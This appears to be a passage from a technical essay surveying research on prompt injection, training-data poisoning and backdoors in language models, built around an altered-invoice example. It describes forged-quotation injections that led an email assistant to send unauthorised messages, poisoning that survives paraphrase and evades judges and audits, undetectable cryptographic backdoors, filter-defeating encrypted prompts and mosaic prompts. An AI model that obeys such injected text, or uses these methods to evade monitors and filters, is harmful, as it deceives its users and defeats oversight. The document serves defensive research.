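Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof that some errors are unavoidable. Applied to the invoice, it compares two situations. In one, the supplier really has moved to account B. In the other, an attacker has sent the same email. Suppose that everything available to the system is identical in both, and that it makes the payment with probability p. It then

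- pays the attacker with probability p, and
- blocks the genuine payment with probability 1 − p.

The two error probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A better model can't change this, because the system has the same information in both situations.

The theorem is conditional. It doesn't prove that every deployment has such a pair of situations, hence the "may" in the title. But for a checker that reads only the text, a pair is easy to construct from any email that is harmless under one request and harmful under another.

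### Supplying context and provenance

The natural approach is to give the checker the missing information. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the agent's response, which is enough to distinguish a translation from a payment.

The user's request may still leave important limits unstated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents on email threads in which a colleague asked for an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, but in 12% when the user had said explicitly that external messages needed approval.

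Even with a clear request, the checker needs provenance to catch the altered invoice, because the request, the email and the proposed payment are all consistent with one another. Provenance is a record of where the account number came from and whether that source is authorised to set it.

The application has to record provenance itself. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which builds provenance into the model's architecture, assumes that a defender cannot rely on the model to infer a text's origin from its content. Another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian supports this assumption. An attacking model had up to 45 attempts per scenario to make an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message without the user's permission. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, it quoted an invented earlier message in which the user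 gave permission. In one example, the assistant flagged the sender's plain claim of authorisation as an injection, but accepted the same claim as the user's own words when it appeared in a forged quotation. A mail server can record who sent an email, but not who wrote the text quoted inside it.

Provenance labels also need to distinguish between parts of the same page. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist in an agent's memory, includes a case in which GPT-5.4 had to record where to send payment for some orders. It used the address in a structured field on one product page and ignored a different address in the buyers' questions on another. The two instructions had nearly the same format, so the model seems to have chosen between them by location. Relying on location works only if outsiders can't write in the structured field or imitate one. *Agent Data Injection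 Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that put quotation marks into an untrusted field so that the model mistakes the text after them for a separate field. One defence it tests adds a random suffix to the names of genuine fields and tells the model to trust only those.

Rewriting makes it harder to track where a claim came from. If the rewriter condenses the email to "The supplier's account is B", the wording is the rewriter's, but the claim still comes from the email. The provenance label must stay attached to the claim through the rewrite, because the checker cannot recover it from the rewritten text N(x).

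Accurate labels still wouldn't expose the altered invoice, because it came from the supplier's real mailbox. The checker would need a fact from outside the email, such as the account number the firm already has on file. A program can compare the two numbers exactly, but a genuine change of bank would also fail the check, so somebody would have to confirm the new number. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, suggests requiring human confirmation for sensitive values such as bank accounts. The person confirming the number needs a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a phone number the firm had before the email arrived.

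## Rewriting training data: poison that survives paraphrase

A phone call can confirm whether an account number is genuine, but poisoned training data may contain nothing false to check. Suppose the firm buys 50,000 sample questions and answers from a contractor to fine-tune its assistant (train an existing model further on a smaller set of texts). An attacker at the contractor wants the assistant to favour a certain supplier. Answers that praise the supplier would be easy to find, so the attacker could instead spread a faint bias across all 50,000, each of them correct and harmless on its own.

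When an assistant reads a cleaned email, any harm has to come from something in that email. In training, each sample changes the model's weights slightly, and these changes add up. A developer who rewrites and re-checks 50,000 samples one at a time therefore doesn't check their combined effect.

### Rewriting with benign examples

Rewriting training data helps against many known attacks. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) mainly addresses backdoors. A backdoor attack adds training samples that pair a trigger, such as a rare word, with a harmful answer. The trained model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Earlier work found that backdoors can persist through later safety training, which is a good reason to remove the poisoned samples before training starts.

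For each training sample, their method finds the three closest matches in a collection of benign texts. It gives these to a language model as examples of safe writing and prompts the model to rephrase the sample without any malicious content. The developer then trains on the rewritten set.

Halloran and Bhatt claim that rewriting with examples is always more likely to produce a benign text than rewriting without them. Their proof treats the rewriter as being in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M). If b stands for the examples, Bayes' theorem gives

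odds of B with examples = [p(b | B) / p(b | M)] × odds of B without examples.

If the ratio in brackets is above 1, the examples make state B more likely. Suppose the probability of B is 60% without examples and the ratio is 2. The odds rise from 1.5 to 3, so the probability of B rises to 75%. If the rewriter produces benign text 95% of the time in state B and 20% of the time in state M, the overall chance of a benign result rises from 65% to about 76%.

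The proof depends on three assumptions:

- The examples affect the output only by changing the probabilities of the two states.
- The examples are more probable under B than under M.
- The rewriter produces benign text more often in state B than in state M. The proof says only "at least as often", but a tie would make the two methods equal.

Halloran and Bhatt justify the second assumption by saying that the examples come from a benign collection. But the method draws on that collection for every sample, poisoned or not, so the examples carry no information about the sample. The assumption has to be about how a particular rewriter responds to benign examples, which only a test can establish. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement. With a ratio of 1.01 instead of 2, the chance of a benign result would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

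The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor, and measured how often the models failed to refuse a request containing the trigger:

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with benign examples | Before training | 30.7% |
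| The same instruction without examples | Before training | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrase | Before training | 41.0% |
| Dynamic Prompt Rewriting | Before training | 42.9% |
| CleanGen | While answering | 49.0% |
| Changed decoding settings | While answering | 67.1% |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% |
| Reduced numerical precision | After training | 71.5% |

They summarise this as a 51% improvement in safety over earlier backdoor defences and a 25.7% improvement over rewriting without examples. Both figures are averages of relative reductions in the attack success rate. The new method's rate is 37% lower than CleanGen's and 54% to 57% lower than those of the other three backdoor defences, for an average of 51%. The 25.7% is the same kind of average across the three other rewriting methods. The average reductions are about 33 and 11 percentage points, respectively. The 51% is high largely because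 three of the four earlier defences barely worked, and nearly a third of attacks still succeeded with the new method.

Each test was severe because half of its 800 training samples were poisoned. However, the triggers included conspicuous strings such as "BadMagic" and were not designed to survive rewriting.

A second experiment used no triggers. Halloran and Bhatt mixed openly harmful samples into a set of 5,000 at a rate of 2%, and the four models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 69%. Plain paraphrasing reduced this only to 62%, and did not reduce it for the two Llama models. The instruction to remove malicious content reduced it to 60% without examples and 31% with them, so most of the reduction here came from the examples.

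The drawbacks were modest. In one test, rewriting with examples extended the whole process from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Fine-tuning on a rewritten version of a harmless data set did not noticeably lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses poisoned data with no trigger and no harmful answers. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's preferences even though the output seems unrelated to them. In earlier experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families.

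They gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. They then discarded every answer that a word filter or a judge model connected with the preference. The remaining data look like an attempt to make a model more concise. In one sample, the answer to a question about converting 15 °C to Fahrenheit is "59°".

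The four targets were the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. Draganov and colleagues trained four "student" models on data for each target, asked them 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country", and counted how often they named the target. With data written by Gemma-3, the averages over the 16 combinations of student and target were:

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Students name the target |
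|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Delete a random 10% of samples | 56% |
| Delete samples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| The same, compared with a clean version of the data | 53% |
| Delete what a judge model finds suspicious | 53% |
| Delete what a judge flags when told the attack and the target | 48% |
| Paraphrase every answer with another model | 36% |

Student models trained on clean data named the target 0.25% of the time. Deleting samples at random appeared to strengthen the attack, but this is probably noise, so differences of about five percentage points mean little. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, removing roughly 30% of the effect.

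Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on the poison itself, an advantage no real defender would have. It sorted samples into five classes, one clean and one for each target, and got 40% right on samples it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing. They then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on only the samples labelled clean. The model named Stalin 0% of the time, down from 65% without a defence. The preference for the other targets remained, at 34% for Catholicism (down from 66%), 56% for Reagan (from 76%) and 36% for the United Kingdom (from 46%). With four detectors that look for unusual samples in a numerical representation of the texts, preference rates were between 30% and 82%.

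Deletion had little chance of working in these tests because every sample in the main data sets was poisoned. In a separate experiment, the strength of the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was as potent as one with 4,000 and 6,000. A filter that deletes part of a fully poisoned set leaves a smaller set that is still fully poisoned. Adding clean data weakens the attack, but the developer needs data known to be clean.

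This dependence on percentage also limits an attacker who contributes only a few samples to a large collection, since they cannot poison all of it as a contractor who supplies the whole data set could.

It is unclear why the preference survives paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during their original training to associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with a country or a person. If part of the signal is in what an answer mentions, a faithful paraphrase would preserve it. For example, one answer in the pro-UK data listed things people forget for a party as "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphraser changed "bin liners" to the American "trash bags" but kept all three items. Open-ended questions, which give the teacher more choice about what to say, produced a stronger effect than questions with few reasonable answers.

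### False claims in web text

Pretraining, a model's original training, uses data largely from the web, where no single attacker controls much of the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated the probability that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying the share of pages with comments (3.4%), the share of comments that survive text extraction (71.9%) and the share that survive filtering (5.5%). The result is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open training set.

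Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text to improve its quality. Graf and colleagues simulated this step with GPT-4o mini, which rewrote each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked which kinds of planted text were still there:

| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
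| Harmful answer: its trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer: its content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| The same claim, still in question-and-answer form | 34.3% |

The rewriter destroyed nearly all the artificial trigger strings, although nobody had told it to look for attacks. Most of the fluent claims survived because a good paraphrase has to keep them. If each document's chance of surviving rephrasing is independent of the earlier filters, an attacker who wants a given number of claims in the final data has to post about 1.5 times as many comments as without rephrasing, and one who wants a given number of triggers has to post about 15 times as many.

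Graf and colleagues tested whether such claims influence a model by training small models on unrephrased poison. The claims made up 0.1% of the training text for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Its preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%, where 50% is neutral, but the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points after ordinary instruction tuning. Claims without question-and-answer labels had about the same effect before tuning but none after it. About half of the claims that survived rephrasing had lost their question-and-answer form, so their influence may fade more easily during later training.

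### Which payloads survive

The three studies measure different things, but their results are compatible once one separates them by what carries the payload:

| What carries the payload | Effect of rewriting |
|---|---|
| An artificial string, such as a trigger | Usually destroys it |
| An openly harmful answer | Paraphrasing mostly keeps it; removing malice with examples more than halves the effect |
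| A fluent false claim | Keeps it in about two-thirds of documents |
| A pattern across harmless samples | Paraphrasing weakens it but leaves most of the effect |

Plain paraphrasing worked nearly as well as the safety instruction without examples in the backdoor tests, where breaking the link between a trigger and an answer is enough. It failed when there was no trigger. The altered invoice showed the same conflict between preserving meaning and removing a payload, but here the conflict affects a whole data set.

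The theorem in *Be Kind, Rewrite* gives no guarantee against Phantom Transfer, because it concerns the probability that each rewritten text is benign, and Draganov and colleagues' samples are already benign before rewriting. Rewriting with examples could still weaken the attack by changing more of the wording or content than a paraphrase does, but that would need a separate test.

The rewriter can also introduce a bias of its own. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it write faithful paraphrases of unrelated texts. Training on these paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced this kind of transfer with a preference for tigers and paraphrased Alpaca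 data. A re-check that compared each paraphrase with its original would accept it because the meaning is intact. A developer who rewrites a data set therefore has to trust the rewriter's preferences as well as its accuracy.

### What a check on each sample can catch

Checking each rewritten sample could catch a known trigger that survived or a harmful answer that the rewriter failed to clean. It could catch a false claim only if the checker knew the claim was false. Many of the claims in the web study were opinions that honest people also post, such as that one make of car is more comfortable than another. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, which relies on where a claim came from rather than how it reads.

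For Phantom Transfer, the limit is mathematical. Let p(s) be the probability that an unbiased model writes the sample s, and q(s) the probability that the biased teacher does. Any check that judges one sample at a time gives the same text the same verdict, whoever wrote it. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by at most

½ Σ |q(s) − p(s)|,

summed over all possible samples. Both models answer "59°" to the temperature question, so samples like that contribute almost nothing. The trained classifier did better than guessing, so the sum is above zero, but it is apparently small enough that a filter must either miss most of the poison or delete a great deal of clean data.

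A check that barely distinguishes poisoned samples from clean ones can still detect poisoning across a whole set. Suppose it flags 5% of clean samples and 6% of poisoned ones, so that a single flag is very weak evidence of poisoning. In a set of 10,000 independent samples, it would flag about 500 if the set were clean and 600 if it were poisoned, and chance typically moves the count by only about 22. The developer could detect the poisoning from the total, but only by knowing that 5% is normal for this kind of data. They would then have to reject the whole set, because deleting the 600 flagged samples would leave 9,400 poisoned ones.

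*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about people who misuse a company's fine-tuning service. Its attacks hide information in the choice between equally harmless wordings, so no sample looks suspicious on its own. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks and gave a GPT-5 judge a full description, including the code that linked wordings to hidden answers. The judge removed all 1,035 coded samples from each set and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A check on single samples can therefore work against a hidden code if the checker already has it. However, the ordinary samples asked their questions in a different format, which made the test easier because the judge could have recognised the format without decoding anything.

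With Phantom Transfer, a judge model told about the attack and the target flagged at most 5.8% of the samples. This is partly because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to screen the answers and had discarded any it linked to the target. A different judge might flag somewhat more, but an attacker who knew which judge the developer used could screen the data with that one too.

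Other researchers are developing checks that examine the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instruction from the data it wrote, even when training on that data barely changes the student. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the gradients of such data (the weight changes it would cause in training) correlate with the hidden direction used to bias the teacher. Recovering an instruction to favour one supplier would be much more useful to the firm than 50,000 verdicts of "harmless".

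### Testing the trained model

The developer can also train the model and then test it for unwanted behaviour. This measures the combined effect of all the samples, so it doesn't matter how faint the pattern is in any one of them.

Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another and a judge reads the conversation, hardly distinguished poisoned models from a clean one. Starting an answer for the model, for instance with "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results. Asking four direct questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?", worked best. They also made a version with a backdoor, in which the model prefers Catholicism only when the prompt mentions Reagan. The table gives the share of audits in which a GPT-5 judge decided, from the answers to the direct questions, that something was wrong with the model:

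| Model | Constant preference for Reagan | Preference behind a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, not poisoned | 30% | 10% |

With direct questions, the judge detected the constant preference in every audit, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of audits. It rarely identified the preference, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of audits of Gemma-3 and none of the audits of the other models. With the backdoor, its explanations mentioned neither Reagan nor Catholicism for any model. A backdoored model shows little unusual behaviour without the trigger, and an auditor has no list of all possible triggers to try.

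The planted preference was also easy to ask about. A preference that appears in only one kind of task is harder to find. In the firm's case, the assistant might answer every general question normally and favour the attacker's supplier only when an employee asks it to compare quotations. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses attacks of this kind, where the auditor does not know which task activates the bias or what content the attacker planted, and cannot access the poisoned data.

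A model that fails an audit is much easier to replace when the poison entered during fine-tuning than when it entered during pretraining. Each open-weight fine-tuning run in the Phantom Transfer study took about an hour on a single graphics processor, so a developer could discard the result and start again from the original model. Graf and colleagues note that removing poison introduced during pretraining may require retraining the model from scratch. Either way, the developer must also find the data that caused the problem, because training again on the same set would probably plant the same preference.

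## Neutralising without detecting: the results of Gluch and Goldwasser

Paraphrasing every answer in the Phantom Transfer data weakened the planted preferences, even though no filter could reliably find them. Rewriting can therefore help even when nobody can tell which texts need it. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) asked whether such a defence can be guaranteed to work. They constructed a task in which a defender can neutralise every efficient attack, although no efficient check can distinguish the attacks from ordinary inputs.

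### Two kinds of defence

They describe the contest between defender and attacker as a protocol with three moves:

1. The defender trains a model f on samples of some task and gives f to the attacker, but may keep some data private.
2. The attacker studies f and sends back a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds, using far fewer new samples than the training took.

In defence by detection, the response is a verdict on whether the batch is suspicious. In defence by mitigation, the defender also returns answers of its own, which can differ from f's. Both kinds of defence have to meet three conditions, apart from a small probability of failure:

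- Correctness: f makes few errors on ordinary inputs.
- Completeness: the defender rarely flags ordinary inputs. This rules out the trivial defence of flagging everything.
- Soundness: no efficient attacker can find inputs that escape the flag and still get wrong answers. For detection, the answers that count are f's. For mitigation, they are the defender's new answers.

The task defines which answers are wrong, so obeying an injected instruction could count as an error. In the pipeline's notation, M(x) corresponds to f's answer, and M(N(x)) is one way to produce a mitigated answer. The definition applies only to the final answer, so it doesn't matter how suspicious N(x) looks.

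### Why the two coincide for classification

For classification tasks, where each input has exactly one right answer, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by neutralisation does.

Turning a detector into a mitigator is easy for every kind of task. The defender returns f's answers together with the detector's verdict. Since the detector flags any batch on which f fails, unflagged answers are nearly always right.

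To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs the mitigator and compares its answers with f's. The detector flags the batch if the mitigator does, or if the two sets of answers differ too often. For a batch of 1,000 inputs and an allowed error rate of 1%, the proof sets the limit at 40 differences. On ordinary inputs, f and the mitigator each make at most 20 errors with high probability, so they differ at most 40 times and the batch passes. Suppose an attack makes f wrong more than 70 times. If the answers still differ at most 40 times, the mitigator must be wrong more than 30 times, which its soundness makes very unlikely.

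The comparison works for classification because two different labels can't both be right. If f classifies an email as an invoice and the mitigator classifies it as an advertisement, at least one of them is wrong. But two good summaries of the same email will almost never match word for word, so a detector based on disagreement would flag nearly everything.

### A task that only mitigation can defend

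A gap is still possible in generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and Goldwasser built a task to show that the gap exists.

An input in this task contains a level k and a proof that k different digital signatures exist, all from a source that nobody can imitate. A valid answer contains a level of at least k + ⌊√k⌋ and the same kind of proof for that level. Signatures come only from samples, so a model trained on more samples can reach higher levels. Each level is half as common as the one below, so nearly all ordinary inputs are at low levels.

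Suppose f has 100 signatures. The attacker gives it an input at level 1 and feeds each answer back in as the next input. If f always climbs by the minimum, the levels are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on. After 21 answers the attacker has an input at level 97. A valid answer to that input would need level 106, so f fails.

The attacker then encrypts this input. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so encryption alone doesn't mark an input as an attack. A detector can't read the level, and any test it computes on the encrypted input gives an encrypted result.

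The mitigator treats every encrypted input as potentially hard and draws ten new samples, which bring its total to 110 signatures, enough to answer anything the attacker could have got from f. Because the encryption is fully homomorphic, the mitigator can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting them, and so produce a valid encrypted answer without learning whether the input was at level 1 or level 97.

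In general, if training takes K samples, mitigation takes on the order of √K and works against attackers whose sample count grows more slowly than K. Detection fails even if the detector can use any polynomial number of samples and the attacker uses only a small, fixed number.

Each cryptographic tool in the construction has a separate job:

| Tool | Its role in the task |
|---|---|
| Strongly unforgeable signatures | Force everyone to get signatures from samples |
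| Zero-knowledge proofs (zk-SNARKs) | Show that the signatures exist without revealing them, so the attacker can't add f's signatures to its own |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Hides the level but lets the mitigator compute an answer |
| The identity-based form of that encryption | Lets the attacker decrypt answers to its own test inputs and confirm that f fails |

The last tool prevents the defender from hiding a stronger model inside f that works only on encrypted inputs, which would leave the attacker unable to tell whether its attack had succeeded. Cryptographers believe that all these tools can be built, but the proof of the separation assumes that they exist.

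Gluch and Goldwasser published this result in April 2025. In their July version, they added a second task, for which they measure computing time instead of samples and use partly different assumptions.

### The revision of October 2026

The October 2026 revision, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, keeps both tasks but now compares two kinds of defence. An "adversarial defence" publishes a model and fixes its rule for flagging inputs before the attacker chooses any. An "active adversarial defence" can keep computing after it sees the attacker's input.

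The time-based task shows why this helps. It uses a long calculation that nobody can shorten much, even with many computers in parallel. An input is the state of the calculation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, also with a proof. A published model can handle ordinary inputs with a single stored state, because one state from late enough in the calculation is a valid answer to nearly all of them. The attacker defeats the model as before, by feeding its answers back to the model until it fails and then encrypting the input it failed on.

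The active defence starts from the state the attacker supplied and runs the calculation √ℓ steps further. If training took a trillion steps and the attacker can run a similar number, the attacker can't get much beyond the trillionth state, so the defence needs about a million more steps. The designer of a published model can't run these extra steps in advance, because they don't know which state the attacker will supply.

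The attack needs about √S runs of the published model, where S is the training budget, so the gap between the computation needed for the attack and for training narrows as the model takes more steps per run. If S is a trillion steps and each run takes 1,000, the attack takes about a billion steps, ignoring smaller factors. If each run took a million steps, the attack would take as many steps as the training did. The separation is therefore most convincing for published models that need little computation per input.

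The revision also changes what explains the defender's success. The April version points out that in the signature task the defender could collect its extra samples during training and keep them secret, so it needs secrecy more than computation after training. The response in the time-based task, by contrast, uses no secret from training.

The new title refers to transferable attacks, which fool every efficient defender, not just one model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, an earlier paper by Gluch and colleagues, proved that every learning task has at least one of a transferable attack, a defence, or a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies a model's output). The April version only partly refuted the conjecture that any task with an attack also has a transferable one, because its attack failed against models trained on slightly more data but still worked on models trained on the same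 amount. The revision goes further with a time-based task in which every published model within the budget has an attack, yet no attacker with a budget of about S can fool every defender that does about √S work after seeing the input.

The result for classification still holds in the new terms. A published defence can run the active defence inside its flagging rule and treat a disagreement as an error, so the active defence has no comparable advantage for classification.

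### What a failed search shows

In the constructed task, a detector can examine an input on which f fails as carefully as its resources allow, find nothing wrong, and let it through. Even a thorough search that finds no harm therefore does not prove that an input is safe.

The defender also has no general, efficient test for whether a mitigated answer is valid. Running such a test on f's answer would reveal whether f had failed, which would make the test a detector, and the theorem rules that out. Confidence in a mitigated answer therefore has to rest on the proof about the procedure that produced it.

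V's verdicts can therefore be a poor measure of how well N works in a pipeline. If V accepts both x and N(x), the rewrite may have been unnecessary, useless or essential. In the loosely similar tests of Soft Instruction Control, automatically disguised injections nearly always got past the detector but rarely beat the full pipeline. An operator who looked only at the detector's verdicts would have missed most of the pipeline's benefit.

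The parallel is only loose, because checking the text in chunks exposed most of those injections. The theorem establishes that the gap exists for some task, but not that reading email is such a task, and nobody has measured anything like it in natural language. The inputs in the proof are signatures, proofs and ciphertexts, with a precise rule for what counts as a valid answer, which English lacks. In a seminar abstract, *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch presents the separation as a rule of thumb for allocating computation at inference time. It may be a good reason to try using more computation there, but it doesn't determine how much a firm should use for its invoice assistant.

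Mitigation also needs enough information to work out a right answer. The mitigator gets this from its extra signatures, or from a state from which it can continue. A rewriter with only the altered invoice has no information from which to work out account A, however long it computes.

### Removing backdoors that nobody can find

The attacker can also be the person who trained the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that such an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. In one version, the model contains a hidden procedure for verifying signatures. Anyone with the signing key can change the model's answer by embedding a small signature in the input, while someone who can only query the model sees nothing unusual.

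In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) proved that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, a property of problems in which the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. In the textbook case, the true function is linear, such as three times the input. A user who wants the value at 10 but fears a backdoor there picks a random number, such as 4, and asks the model about 4 and 6, which add up to 10. The answers, 12 and 18, add up to 30, the value at 10. The attacker has prepared the input 10, but can't have prepared most of the random numbers the user might pick. The user repeats this with other random numbers and combines the results in a way that removes the influence of occasional wrong answers.

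This local method corrects one input at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Their global method takes more computation but removes all backdoors at once if the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one with a strong component that follows a simple repeating pattern. Neither method needs access to the model's code or parameters. Both depend on a property of the true answers, which the attacker can't change.

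The equivalence for classification assumes an honest trainer, so it doesn't rule out this result, where mitigation works and detection fails even though each input again has one right answer. Detection also has a different meaning in the two papers. An undetectable backdoor is one that a user can't find by testing the model in advance. Once a triggered input arrives, a large difference between the model's answer and the corrected one would be good evidence that something is wrong.

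The linear trick has no known equivalent for language, since nobody can work out the right response to an invoice by adding up the responses to random emails. SmoothLLM's vote over altered copies has a similar aim, but it relies on the alterations breaking the attack while leaving the request readable.

### Models that no filter can protect

Mitigation also has limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some language models, no prompt filter can work if it runs much faster than the model.

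The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The solver has to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The maker knows the two primes whose product is n and can take a shortcut. For n = 33 = 3 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver does ten squarings and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keeps the remainder 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. When t is huge and the primes are large, the shortcut is still quick, but the solver has to do all t squarings.

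The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, which a language model needs to choose its words. If a sentence could equally well contain "invoice" or "bill", the choice can carry one bit. The attacker uses these bits as the source of randomness when generating an innocent-looking prompt. Any filter without time to solve the puzzle is practically unable to distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request. On ordinary prompts it almost always behaves like a normal model.

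The target has to be built to do all this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that security flaws which once looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts. This is a fair reason to take the construction seriously. But they also conclude that filters outside a model cannot achieve safety, while the theorem proves only that some model defeats all fast filters, not that any model in use does.

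This theorem also does not cover a checker as large as the main model. Two further results cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key that the attacker uses.

Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that rewrite the prompt. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then a hidden request can survive a filter limited to those edits. A full paraphrase would probably replace many of the word choices that carry the message, and they note that nobody can yet build a watermark that provably survives every rewrite that keeps the meaning. Their result is compatible with Gluch and Goldwasser's proof that rewriting beats detection on one task, because Ball and colleagues construct a different task, on which both detection and limited rewriting fail.

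### Harmful wholes made of harmless pieces

Both constructions hide the harm inside a single input. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler method, the mosaic prompt, which needs no cryptography. A user splits a forbidden request into parts and asks for each in a separate conversation. One example makes spyware by combining an email that invites someone to open an attachment with two short programs that each have legitimate uses. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can classify every part correctly and still not prevent the result.

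A user can extract a forbidden text even if only two outputs are permitted, by assigning 0 to one and 1 to the other and having the model report the text one bit per request. At eight bits per character, a text of 100 characters takes 800 requests. This assumes that the model can compute the text and encode it reliably, and that no input filter blocks the instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can judge a model's output by its meaning, since any harmless text could be a coded version of a harmful one. They prove that such a filter must permit everything or nothing if it has to reject any text that the user might be able to decode into something harmful, using any possible code. This standard is very strict because it includes even a code that is just a table matching "good morning" with a harmful text, and a user with that table already has the harmful text. The argument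 is more worrying when the model encrypts something that the user doesn't know.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that mosaic prompts have a similar limit. The user has to know how the parts fit together, so asking for single letters is useless to someone who doesn't already know the text.

An attacker who sends emails to an assistant has an easier task, because the assistant may put the parts together itself. Suppose one email gives account B as the supplier's collections account, and another, a week later, mentions that the collections department now handles July invoices. Neither requests a payment, and a checker that reads each email separately has little reason to reject either. An assistant that reads both may pay account B. Checking every pair of emails would help here, but 100 emails make 4,950 pairs, and the attacker could spread the information across three emails. A checker that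 read all the emails together would see what the assistant sees, but the same text could mislead it.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security. Their suggestions include access controls, which separate trusted from untrusted sources and limit what untrusted text can affect.

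## Guarantees about actions instead of text: PlanTERS and SPILLWAY

Access controls let a developer assume that a text is still hostile after cleaning and limit what the agent can do after reading it. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by splitting the agent in two. A planner turns the user's request into a program of tool calls before any untrusted text arrives, and never reads that text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts the information the program needs. An instruction in an email therefore can't add a tool call to the program.

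The email can still cause a wrong answer. If the program asks the second model for the supplier's account number, the white line in the invoice might make that model answer "B". CaMeL tries to contain such errors by tagging each value with its origin and checking the tags against a policy before every call.

Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that the argument for CaMeL's security is based on its design, not on a proof. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, provides proofs for agents with a fixed plan, but these proofs cover leaks of private data, not every harmful action.

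### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

In PlanTERS, every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through a monitor, a trusted program that allows or denies it. A language model does the steps that require one, such as summarising an email, but it may follow an instruction in the text it has read and request a tool call that is not in the plan.

The classical standard for such a system is noninterference, under which nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. This is too strict for a useful agent. If Alice tells her assistant to use her calendar to answer meeting requests, anyone who requests a meeting learns something private, as she intended. A developer could instead specify what the agent may release, but would have to do so for every task.

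Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

More precisely, two runs of an agent leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

- the first run has secrets σ₁ and the second has σ₂,
- the attacker supplies the same text in both, and
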